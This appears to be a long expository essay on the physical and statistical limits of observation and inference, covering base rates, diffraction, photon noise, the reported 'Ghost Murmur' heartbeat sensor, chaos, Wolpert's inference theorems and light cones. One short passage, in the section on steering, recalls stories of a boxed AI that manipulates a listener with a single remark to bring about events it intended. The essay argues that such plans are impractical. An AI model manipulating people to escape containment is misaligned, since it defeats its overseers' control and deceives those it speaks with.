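A working system may have to find a few people among millions. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are targets, and a test has 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of targets) and 99% specificity (it clears 99% of everyone else). The test flags 99 of the targets, but it also flags about 100,000 of the other 9,999,900 people. A flagged person therefore has only about a one in a thousand chance of being a target.

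An experiment hides this problem if it tests equal numbers of people with and without the trait. Vaniver notes that Wang and Kosinski, whose network judged sexual orientation from dating photographs, used equal numbers of gay and straight faces. If the network were right about 80% of each group in a population where 5% of people are gay, only about 17% of the people it labelled gay would be gay.

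The same issue arises in matching accounts, because many of the people an observer searches for may have no second account to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of people searched for who have a match. Among those people, the system finds the right match for a share T and settles on a wrong one for a share M. Among people with no match, it wrongly supplies one for a share F. Then

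precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, precision depends mostly on F. The researchers report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, their method finds at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That requires F to be no more than about one in a million. But they tested only 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to measure such a low rate. Even if none of them produced a false match, F could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the method's answers would be right.

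A second source can repair the problem if its errors are independent of the first's, so that a person who is not a target is no more likely to trigger a false alarm on one test after triggering one on the other. Of the 99 targets and 100,000 others already flagged, a second independent test of the same quality leaves 98 targets and about 1,000 others, which raises a flagged person's chance of being a target to 9%. A third leaves 97 targets and about 10 others, which raises the chance to 91%.

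Adding more tests does not solve the problem if the tests share a cause of error. For example, if 10,000 people, a tenth of the first test's false alarms, were flagged because they closely resemble a target, and every later test wrongly flags them too, then a flagged person's chance of being a target never rises above about 1%, however many tests are added.

Repeating a test on the same data has a similar weakness. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, and it was wrong every time for 63% of them. Repetition did help show which answers to trust. The model gave the same name in all five runs for about a third of the comments, and roughly three-quarters of those names were right. Switching to another language model may not add much independence either, since one model's familiarity with a writer also predicted how well other models did.

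A different kind of record can help far more. Suppose a building's door log shows that 500 people went in, including all 100 targets. Applied only to those 500, the original test flags 99 targets and about four others, because one person in five is now a target, instead of one in 100,000. This only works if the log is complete. If half the targets had climbed in through a window, the search would miss those 50 people however good the test was.

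## What can a sensor not detect, however good it is?

The Wi-Fi receivers and most of the cameras in these experiments were close to the people or objects they recorded. At greater distances, physics limits what any single instrument can capture.

### Blur

Light is a wave, and a lens or mirror catches only part of each wavefront. The light therefore spreads slightly, an effect called diffraction, and a single point appears in the image as a small disc. For a circular lens or mirror of diameter D and light of wavelength λ, two points look separate only if the angle between them, in radians, is at least about

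θ = 1.22 λ / D.

Multiplying this angle by the distance gives the smallest detail the instrument can resolve. A satellite 500 km up with a 2.4 m mirror, the size of Hubble's, could resolve details of about 13 cm in green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres. A person would appear as a few blurred dots, and a number plate would be unreadable. Resolving 1 mm from the same height would require a mirror about 300 m wide, though a lens 5 cm wide could do it from 80 m away.

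Prior knowledge can partly compensate for diffraction. An observer who knows that a blurred disc comes from one lamp can estimate the disc's centre to within a small fraction of its width. The error is roughly the width divided by the square root of the number of photons (particles of light) collected. With 10,000 photons, the satellite could locate the lamp to within about a millimetre, assuming still air and a perfectly steady mirror. Telling whether there were two lamps a millimetre apart would be far harder.

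An observer may be able to identify someone without a picture. Wi-Fi at 5 gigahertz has a wavelength of 6 cm, so an antenna one metre wide could resolve details no smaller than about 70 cm from ten metres away, which is too coarse to show a face. Researchers in Karlsruhe could still use Wi-Fi to recognize people by their walk.

### Too few photons

Photons arrive at random times even from a perfectly steady lamp. If a sensor collects N independent photons on average, the count typically varies by √N between exposures, so the relative error is

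√N / N = 1/√N.

A sensor that collects ten thousand photons can measure brightness to about 1%, and one that collects a million can measure it to about 0.1%. Each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as much light.

Suppose a heartbeat changes the brightness of someone's skin by 0.1%. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons per frame can't show the change, because its count varies randomly by about 1%. Averaging a hundred such pixels reduces the variation to 0.1%, which helps explain why software that reads a pulse from video combines many pixels. At twice the distance, the same lens collects a quarter as many photons from the same patch of skin, so the relative error doubles.

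The 1/√N rule assumes that the photons are independent. Physicists can prepare entangled photons, which share a joint quantum state and give more strongly correlated results than independent photons. With N entangled photons and no losses, the error can in principle fall as 1/N, which is called the Heisenberg limit. A million photons would then give a precision of one part in a million instead of one in a thousand.

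Photon loss removes most of this advantage. In some highly entangled states, losing a single photon spoils the effect however many photons remain, as *Effects of photon losses on phase estimation near the Heisenberg limit* (2009) explains. *The elusive Heisenberg limit in quantum enhanced metrology* (2012) proves that under common kinds of noise, including photon loss, even the best quantum strategy generally beats the 1/√N rule only by a constant factor.

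Squeezed light, which varies less than ordinary light in the property that the experimenter measures, shows how large that factor can be. Set the variance of ordinary light (the square of its typical variation) to 1, and let V be the variance of the squeezed light. If a fraction η of the light reaches the detector, the variance there is

ηV + (1 − η).

The second term is ordinary quantum noise that enters in place of the lost light. In an example from *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), V = 0.01 and half the light is lost, so the variance rises about fiftyfold, to roughly half that of ordinary light. Even perfect squeezing, with V = 0, leaves a variance of 1 − η. An instrument that loses 10% of its light can still reduce its random error, at best to about a third of what it would be with ordinary light.

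A camera watching a room loses far more light. A matt surface scatters light in all directions, and a 5 cm lens ten metres away catches only about six photons in every million, so squeezing could improve precision by only a few parts per million. According to the 2026 review, quantum error correction, a technique from quantum computing, can restore the 1/N scaling, but only if the errors and the signal affect the light in different ways. It also requires an experimenter to control the light throughout, which an observer relying on someone else's ceiling lamp cannot do.

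### A heartbeat in the desert

Some traces fade with distance much faster than light does. In April 2026, the New York Post reported that the CIA had found an American airman hiding in the mountains of southern Iran by detecting his heartbeat with a magnetic sensor called Ghost Murmur. NDTV's *Ghost Murmur* quotes a source who told the Post, "In the right conditions, if your heart is beating, we will find you." President Trump said the CIA had located the man from 40 miles away.

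The heart does produce a magnetic field. Roth (2023), in *Biomagnetism*, gives its strength as 50 to 100 picotesla (pT), or trillionths of a tesla, compared with about 30 million for the Earth's field. In Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*, the physicist John Wikswo says that the surface of the chest is about 10 cm from the source, and that the signal is a thousand times weaker at one metre. From a distance, the heart acts like a tiny bar magnet, whose field falls with the cube of the distance r:

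B(r) = 50 pT × (0.1 m / r)³.

Suppose that there is no other magnetic field nearby and that the sensor has a noise level S of 1 femtotesla (fT, a thousandth of a picotesla) per root hertz. This unit means that averaging for T seconds reduces the noise to about S/√T. The signal then matches the noise when

T = (S/B)².

At 10 m the heart's field is 0.05 fT, a twentieth of S, so the averaging takes 20² = 400 seconds. The field falls with the cube of the distance, so the averaging time grows with the sixth power of the distance.

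| Distance | Heart's field (fT) | Time for signal to match noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 50 | Less than one heartbeat |
| 10 m | 0.05 | About 7 minutes |
| 100 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | About 13 years |
| 1 km | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | About 13 million years |
| 64 km (40 miles) | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | About 9 × 10¹⁷ years |

The result does not depend much on the exact strength of the heart's field. *Ultrasensitive Magnetic Field Sensors for Biomedical Applications* gives a peak of about 25 pT, which would quadruple every wait, while Roth's upper figure of 100 pT would cut every wait to a quarter. At 100 m, the wait would be between 3 and 51 years.

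The other assumptions mostly favour the device. A signal that only matches the noise is weak evidence, and making it five times as strong as the noise takes 25 times as long. The formula also treats the heartbeat as perfectly regular, so that successive beats add up. The Post's source said Ghost Murmur used defects in synthetic diamonds, and diamond sensors are much noisier than 1 fT per root hertz. At 1 pT per root hertz, the averaging would take a million times longer, which is 13 years even at a distance of 10 m.

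Other magnetic fields can also mask the heart's. The Earth's field is nearly constant, so it does not drown out the heart's, but Roth explains that its small variations still tend to mask a heartbeat. When Gerhard Baule and Richard McFee first recorded the heart's field in 1963, they worked in a remote spot with two coils, one of them over the heart. Noise from far away was the same in both coils, so they cancelled it by subtracting one signal from the other.

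This subtraction would also remove most of the signal from a distant heart, about 97% of it if the heart were 100 m away and the coils one metre apart. Another early researcher, David Cohen, used a shielded room that cut magnetic noise a thousandfold, but rescuers would have to find the man before they could build one around him.

Recent diamond sensors have not removed these obstacles. PRISMA++'s *Diamond magnetometers can open a new window into heart activity* (2026) describes three systems that measured the heart's magnetic field, a technique that needs no skin contact. The Quantum Insider's *Did a Quantum Sensor Help Rescuers Find a Downed American Pilot?* (2026) reviewed recent studies of such sensors and found none close to what the Post described. In one study, researchers had to combine many heartbeats and filter the data heavily to see the signal clearly.

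A secret sensor could be better than anything published, but for the signal to match the noise within a day, its noise would have to be lower than the calculation assumes by a factor of about 70,000 at 1 km and about 18 billion at 40 miles. It would also pick up what the physicist Chad Orzel, speaking to Scientific American, called "the heartbeats of the sheep and dogs and jackrabbits". So the CIA almost certainly didn't find him with the reported device. Orzel suspects that someone was teasing a reporter or spreading disinformation.

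### Limits from quantum mechanics

The uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a momentum (its mass times its velocity). If Δx and Δp are the uncertainties in the two, then

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the uncertainty in velocity is at least 580 km per second. For a one-gram keypad button located just as precisely, it can be as small as 5 × 10⁻²² metres per second. After a century, that would have added less than a fiftieth of an atom's width to the uncertainty in the button's position. An observer who wants to know which button someone pressed doesn't need anything like that precision.

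Measurement can also disturb an object. Locating an electron with light requires at least one photon to bounce off it, which changes the electron's momentum unpredictably. But filming a hand in a lit room adds no disturbance, because the photons that enter the camera have already bounced off the hand. In ordinary room light, a hand scatters more than 10¹⁵ photons a second, and huge numbers of them carry much the same information about its position. A thousand cameras could each catch some of them without affecting the hand or each other.

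The no-cloning theorem states that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine correctly copies a particle in state |0⟩ to give |00⟩, meaning two particles in state 0, and copies |1⟩ to give |11⟩. A particle can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must act on each part of the combination separately, which produces

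(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two true copies would instead be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

These are different states, so the machine fails on the superposition.

The theorem does not protect a secret like a PIN. The machine in the proof copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly, and the digits of a PIN are like those two states, in that anyone can read them and write them down again. A reader of Aaronson's post on privacy suggested that the theorem gives citizens some protection, because a spy agency could never determine their exact internal state without erasing them. That may protect a person's microstate, but a secret gets the same protection only if someone deliberately puts it into a quantum state, as quantum key distribution does.

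### Moving closer, or using another trace

An observer can often overcome the limits of distance by moving the sensor closer. Halving the distance halves the size of the smallest detail a lens can resolve and quadruples the number of photons it collects. It also cuts the averaging time needed to detect a heartbeat by a factor of 64.

The observer may not know where to put the sensor. The Post's source compared the search to hearing a voice in a stadium the size of "a thousand square miles of desert". Putting every point in that area within 10 m of a magnetic sensor would take about ten million sensors.

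A person's tools may be easier to detect than their heart. War on the Rocks' *Quantum’s Quietest Branch* reports that an array of magnetic sensors at a mine tracked a screwdriver that someone carried through a tunnel beneath 20 m of rock. The array could detect fields somewhat below one picotesla, but a heart's magnetic field at 20 m is less than a hundred-thousandth of a picotesla.

The missing airman also had a radio beacon. Fast Company's *That 'quantum heartbeat detector' allegedly used to find the lost US pilot?* says it guided troops to him, but NDTV reports that rescuers could not determine his exact position from it. Trump said the man had called for help with "a very sophisticated beeper-type apparatus", according to Fortune (2026).

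His body heat was another possible clue, because the Post's source mentioned the contrast at night between a living body and the desert floor. A thermal camera with a 10 cm lens, working at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, can resolve details about 60 cm across from 5 km away. That is enough to detect a warm person against cold ground, but not to identify them. Rock blocks infrared light, though, so a man deep in a crevice would be visible only from certain angles.

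## How far can reasoning replace missing observations?

If no sensor can reach a fact, an observer may still be able to infer it from other observations. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough reasoner would need very few of them. He imagined a "Bayesian superintelligence", which gives every theory a probability and adjusts it with each new piece of evidence. He wrote that such a reasoner, with only a webcam, would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

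In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker in binary code, sending about four million bits, enough for one crude picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and scientists spend each decade studying the ones they have. They work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, then find equations for how the objects move. By the fifth picture, they know almost exactly what to expect.

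Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he thinks these limits lie far above anything humans have achieved.

### What three frames of an apple show

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the claim in 2023. Titotal took it to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the reasoner's list of theories, and that even one or two would make relativity a serious contender.

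The first frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, the patches of colour near its middle shift further than those near its edge, and some disappear around the side. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. If its heights in the three frames are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the change in its movement between frames is

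x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁.

In a video at 30 frames a second, an apple in free fall drops about 1.1 cm farther between each pair of frames than between the pair before, which a webcam could detect. Two positions give only a speed, and checking that the acceleration is constant takes at least four. A community summary on LessWrong therefore puts the number too low when it says that one or two frames would be enough to deduce something like constant acceleration. After four frames, each new one adds less, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 would reveal that the first 2,000 did not.

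The frames show how the apple falls but not why. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, so two falling apples should also drift together. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each apple by 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (The acceleration in titotal's essay is about ten times too small, but its argument still holds.) Over three frames, each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does.

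Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two balls in the 1790s. He used a ball of about 160 kg and a delicate balance, and he enclosed the apparatus to keep out moving air. titotal writes that an experiment like this "cannot be conducted by accident".

The frames also fit many other theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up downwards unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. One reader replied that a good reasoner would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, so a planet isn't such a strange idea. Even so, a reasoner could not tell from the frames that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because over a fall of one metre that law changes the apple's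 acceleration by only three parts in ten million.

Relativity is harder still to support. In Bayesian terms, the odds between relativity (R) and Newton's theory (N) after seeing the data D are

P(R|D) / P(N|D) = [P(D|R) / P(D|N)] × [P(R) / P(N)].

The first factor on the right compares how well the two theories predict the data, and the second is the odds before seeing the data. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton are around one part in a billion. The apple falls about 2 cm in three frames, so the two predictions of its position differ by less than the width of an atom. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, so the first factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

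The evidence that did favour relativity came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory predicts.

### Megabytes of detail and short theories

Several readers of titotal's essay thought it underestimated how much information a picture contains. One argued that a computer program could state general relativity or quantum field theory in less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while a couple of images hold megabytes. If each bit can eliminate half the alternatives, the images should provide far more data than is needed to single out the right theory.

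This calculation assumes that the bits are relevant to the question. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on gives hardly more information than a toy one. To explain the picture, the theory needs a description of the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. Another reader thought that this description would be much longer than the laws, so a reasoner that prefers short explanations might choose the wrong laws if they led to the picture more directly. The first reader guessed that about a megabyte would be enough for the description. Nobody in the exchange calculated its length. However many bits a picture contains, it cannot distinguish between two theories that both predict it.

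Other readers suggested studying the light instead of the apple's fall. Reflections on the apple, or the bending of light in drops of water, might lead a reasoner to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity, roughly as Einstein reached it. titotal answered that a webcam records only three colour intensities for each pixel, through filters the reasoner knows nothing about, whereas a physicist would want the full spectrum.

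One reader defended relativity as simple, arguing that its equations are short and that a mind used to curved geometry might find them as natural as Newton's. titotal accepted this for someone who knows as much about light as Einstein did, but not for a reasoner with three pictures. If the reader is right, though, relativity would rank highly because of its prior odds, before the reasoner had seen any pictures.

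Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". The literal claim may well be true, since a reasoner that can list every short theory will have relativity on the list. But considering an answer is much easier than having grounds to believe it. For example, anyone can write out all 10,000 four-digit PINs without knowing which one is right.

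titotal concedes that no real artificial intelligence would be limited to a few frames. It could read physics books or order an experiment. That would give it more observations, not a way of doing without them.

### General laws and particular facts

Reasoning works well on the law of gravity because the law applies everywhere. Every tide, orbit and falling apple is evidence about it, and one formula can replace an enormous table of measurements. A random PIN leaves only a few traces, which come from choosing, storing and using it. An observer who misses those traces cannot work out the PIN by studying something else.

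The difference is whether the data can be compressed, meaning described in fewer bits than they contain. Most strings of bits cannot be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in a thousand, for example, can be shortened by more than ten bits. If a bank issues a million random PINs, there is almost certainly no rule much shorter than the list itself from which a reasoner could work them out.

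A reader of titotal's essay compared the problem to astronomy. Astronomers can detect a planet from the slight, periodic dimming of its star, work out what the star is made of from its light, and make reasonable guesses about the planet's winds, but they cannot tell where its islands are. The winds follow largely from general laws and a few measurable quantities, while the islands depend on a long history of accidents that a distant telescope does not record.

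However, people can conclude too soon that a fact is unknowable. Sunlight carries evidence of what the sun is made of, but another reader imagined someone in the 1500s insisting that nobody could ever learn this, because nobody could go there for a sample. To interpret that evidence, people still needed an instrument to split the light and laboratory samples to compare it with.

General knowledge can sometimes bring an observer close to a private fact. A single faulty gene causes Huntington's disease, and well under one person in a thousand has the disease. But someone whose parent had it normally has a one in two chance of having inherited the gene. An observer who knows about the parent and understands the rule of inheritance therefore lacks only one bit of information. Further study of genetics cannot supply that bit, because chance determined at conception whether the person inherited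 the gene. A blood test can supply it, and a camera that detects the first changes in how the person moves might too.

For some purposes, the observer would not need the last bit. An insurer could refuse to cover anyone with an affected parent, even though half of those people don't have the gene. Guesses about opinions and habits work in the same way. If 90% of people with a certain background vote for one party, guessing that they all do will be right 90% of the time, but the observer needs more information about individuals to find out which guesses are wrong.

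### Chaos and the limits of forecasts

Even an observer who knows the laws and has measured everything relevant may be unable to say what happens next. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after time t it is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at

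T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Another thousandfold improvement extends it by only the same amount.

In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, as Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. An uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. If the ball's position could only be measured to within a thousand atoms' width, the prediction would be about four bounces shorter. Predicting four more bounces would require locating the ball to within a thousandth of an atom's width, even though its surface is made of jostling atoms.

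Weather forecasts have a similar limit. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than consulting the historical climate of the place. Selz and Craig write in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in conventional simulations, tiny errors grow quickly where warm air rises and moisture condenses, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

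The limit on weather forecasts may be stricter than the formula suggests. When errors grow exponentially, an observer can always forecast further ahead by measuring more precisely. But Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that the equations of fluid flow seem to have a fixed horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so measuring finer detail adds less and less time. Suppose that measuring swirls half as wide adds one day to a forecast, halving the width again adds half a day, and the next halving adds a quarter of a day. However many times the observer repeats this, the total gain stays below two days.

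Better reasoning can help an observer get closer to the limit. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 fairly simple chaotic systems. The best were large machine-learning models with no built-in knowledge of such systems, and some of their predictions remained accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so over 24 of them an error grows by a factor of about 26 billion. A computer can supply the state of a simulated system precisely enough to allow for that growth, but few instruments could measure a real system so precisely.

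*How chaotic is chaos?*, an essay on such forecasts, calls any claim of accuracy beyond one Lyapunov time dubious, even for a model trained to an error of one in a million. That seems too strict, because an error that small, growing at the average rate, takes about 14 Lyapunov times to reach the size of the whole system. But the essay is right that a good fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate long forecast.

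### Are people chaotic?

Heninger and Johnson's argument applies to human behaviour only where the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties until they change what someone does. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence. Single neurons can fire chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. In one network of guinea pig neurons, an observer loses one bit of information about the state every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten bits, so it would extend a forecast by a tenth of a second at most. The human retina can also become chaotic. When a light flashes slowly, the retina responds identically to each flash, but above 9 flashes a second only every other response is the same, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the responses never settle into a pattern.

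The evidence for the whole brain is weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, with one bit of information lost every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a thousandfold better measurement would extend a prediction by three to five seconds. For ordinary brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise. It is also uncertain whether the amplification continues from atoms up to behaviour. If some intermediate level averages out the fluctuations below it, atomic uncertainty might never affect a decision.

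Chaos in neurons does not make everything a person does unpredictable. AI Impacts itself calls the strong version of the claim "clearly false", because people can predict some behaviour long in advance. A cardholder types the same PIN every day even though their neurons never fire in exactly the same way twice, and people remember names, passwords and old grudges for decades. Chaos therefore does more to hide choices people have yet to make than secrets they already remember.

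### Steering and useful guesses

A LessWrong reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that we can't infer how well anyone can play from the difficulty of predicting an idealized table. A player does not have to foresee every bounce. Heninger describes how experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

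A chaotic system's sensitivity to small disturbances makes it hard to predict but can also make it easy to influence. According to AI Impacts, controlling such a system requires corrections of the same kind as the disturbances it amplifies, and they must come faster than the Lyapunov time. If atomic noise in the brain affects behaviour, complete control of that behaviour would require atomic adjustments inside the brain. Partial control is much easier. For example, an observer can make someone's location at noon tomorrow more predictable by inviting them to lunch.

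Steering works only while the observer can keep making corrections. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recalls stories in which an artificial intelligence locked in a box makes one remark that slightly alters the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a long chain of events that the machine intended. Such a plan would require predicting every later encounter without a chance to correct any of them. Steering is also of limited use for discovering facts that already exist. A well-judged question might get a witness to talk, but the observer cannot influence a conversation that took place in 1950.

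An observer may also be satisfied with probabilities. Heninger and Johnson note that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not, which is why people can describe next July's climate but not its weather. Suppose that each of a thousand shoppers has an independent 70% chance of buying a product. An observer who predicts that every shopper will buy it will be wrong about roughly 300 of them, but can expect total sales to be within about 30 of 700. That would be enough for a shopkeeper, but not for someone who needs to know what a particular shopper will do.

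Some chaotic systems can't be predicted even statistically, because their statistics change unpredictably or because they can settle into several quite different patterns depending on how they start. AI Impacts thinks this is common when people's brains behave chaotically.

### Questions that an observer cannot answer

The limits discussed so far depend on noise, missing data or the growth of errors. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved two limits that would remain in a universe without chaos or quantum effects, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. They arise because the observer is part of the universe it is asking about. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler version.

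Wolpert uses the term "inference device" for anything that observes, predicts or remembers. He describes such a device by two functions of the universe's whole history u. The setup function X(u) gives the device's configuration, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, either yes (1) or no (−1). To infer a quantity Γ, a device must have, for every possible value γ, a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" This definition is generous because a device counts as inferring Γ even if its answers are right by accident.

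The first result is that every device has some question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly. Imagine a device that lights a green lamp for yes and a red lamp for no, and ask it, "Will you light the red lamp?" If it lights the green one, it has said yes, but the red lamp is off. If it lights the red one, it has said no, but the red lamp is on. Either way it is wrong. In symbols, a correct answer would require

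Y = −Y,

which is impossible when Y is 1 or −1.

The device also fails on a question about noon that need not mention the lamp. In Laplace's clockwork universe, let V be the set of noon states that follow from every possible state in which the green lamp is on at 11 o'clock. Suppose we ask the device before 11 whether the universe will be outside V at noon. If it answers yes at 11 by lighting the green lamp, the universe will be inside V. If it answers no, leaving the green lamp off, the universe will be outside V, so it is wrong either way.

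Laplace's demon therefore cannot be part of the universe and still answer every question about it. Adding a second demon to answer the first one's difficult questions does not help, because the two together form a larger device with a difficult question of its own. The proof does not rule out an intellect that watches from outside the universe.

The second result concerns two devices that are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert proves that they cannot each infer the other's answer. Suppose that Alice and Bob could. Then Bob could take the question "Is Alice answering yes?" and be sure to be right, so his answer would always match hers:

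B = A.

Alice could take the question "Is Bob answering no?" and be sure to be right, so her answer would always be the opposite of his:

A = −B.

Because the two are distinguishable, someone can ask both questions at once. Both equations then hold, which gives A = −A. This is impossible, so at least one of the two cannot infer the other. In practice, Alice might wait for Bob to answer and then read his face, but Bob could not be certain of her answer in advance. Therefore, in any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

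*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that a reasoner that follows an algorithm cannot, in general, compute how far ahead it can predict. This doesn't rule out finding the limit in particular cases, as Heninger did for pinball.

Wolpert's theorems rule out total knowledge, but they don't protect ordinary secrets. He also proves that for any quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it, and he remarks that the limits are often irrelevant because people want answers to particular questions. The device with the lamps fails on a question about its own answer, but the first digit of someone's PIN stays the same whichever lamp comes on. The theorems also concern guaranteed correctness, so they don't prevent an observer from being right about nearly everything else.

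A person could create the same difficulty by watching the lamps and doing the opposite of whatever the device predicts. But the device could make its prediction where the person can't see it, and even a prediction that people know about can come true. Wolpert criticizes earlier writers for saying that a forecast can never allow for the effect of its own announcement, since engineers routinely design systems that account for such feedback. If forecasting a busy evening at a restaurant would put some diners off, a forecaster who knows roughly how many can lower the figure to match. A person can defeat a prediction only by reacting to it, and no reaction can change which PIN someone chose last year.

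## What does the speed of light put out of reach?

A sensor can record only signals that reach it, however sensitive it is. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so signals can reach an event only from a limited set of earlier events, called its past light cone. Its future light cone is the set of later events that a signal from it could reach. On a graph with time running upwards and distance running sideways, the two sets look like cones that meet at the event.

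### Delays on Earth and in space

On Earth, the speed of light puts almost nothing out of reach. The far side of the globe is about 20,000 km away along the surface, a distance light could cover in 0.07 seconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space, but if someone in Sydney types a PIN in front of a camera, a thief in London could still have the pictures in about a tenth of a second.

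The delays grow with distance. According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and about four hours and ten minutes to reach Neptune. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.24 light-years away, so an observer there would now see Earth as it was in 2022. In all these cases the signal is delayed, but a sensor already in place will eventually receive it.

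### Light that has already left

An observer who had no sensor in place can't catch up with the light later. Suppose two people went for a walk in 1950 and nobody filmed them. Some of the sunlight that bounced off them went up through a clear sky and is now 76 light-years away. A probe launched today at 99% of the speed of light would start 76 light-years behind that light and fall another light-year behind every century.

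The walk is inside the past light cone of everyone alive today, but the light that could have shown it to them has already gone past. Ord (2021) makes the same point about astronomy in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Telescopes mostly show events on the edge of the past light cone, because nothing preserved the light that arrived earlier from events inside it, and very few particles travel slowly enough to arrive now and carry information about those events.

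A telescope 76 light-years away could receive the light from the walk this year. But to make out details one metre across, it would need a mirror about 440 million km wide, nearly three times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Its images would take another 76 years to reach Earth.

A reflector in space could send light from Earth back to us. For light from 1950 to return in 2026, the reflector must have been 38 light-years away in 1988. In *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past* (2009), slides for a lecture at Harvard, the physicist Charles Bennett calls such returning signals "extraterrestrial fossils". He thinks people could arrange in advance for old television broadcasts or views of the Earth to return this way, or that it might happen by accident. Astronomers already use a similar effect, in which hot gas in clusters of galaxies scatters ancient radiation towards Earth. *Causal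 structures in cosmology* (2016) notes that this reveals some features of the interior of our past light cone.

The observer could instead look for a trace that stayed behind. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) describes "geological" evidence about the early universe, such as the present mix of chemical elements near Earth. Similarly, one of the two people on the walk might have written about it in a diary.

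### Why the Earth cannot keep a complete record

Bennett argues that most events leave no lasting trace on Earth. The planet absorbs sunlight and sends roughly the same amount of energy back into space as infrared radiation. That radiation carries away entropy, which here means the number of bits needed to specify its microstate. If the Earth radiates a power P at temperature T, the outflow in bits per second is

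(4/3) × P / (kT ln 2),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The factor of 4/3 applies to thermal radiation that streams into empty space. The Earth gives off about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, as much as a perfectly black planet of its size would at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so the outflow is roughly 7 × 10³⁷ bits a second.

Counting photons gives a similar answer. At 255 kelvin the average photon carries about 9.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Earth emits about 1.3 × 10³⁷ photons a second. *On burning a lump of coal* (2015) calculates that a black furnace transfers about 3.9 bits per photon, which would make the total 5 × 10³⁷ bits a second. This is lower than the earlier estimate because 3.9 bits is the entropy that the hot body loses, and radiation escaping into empty space carries a third more.

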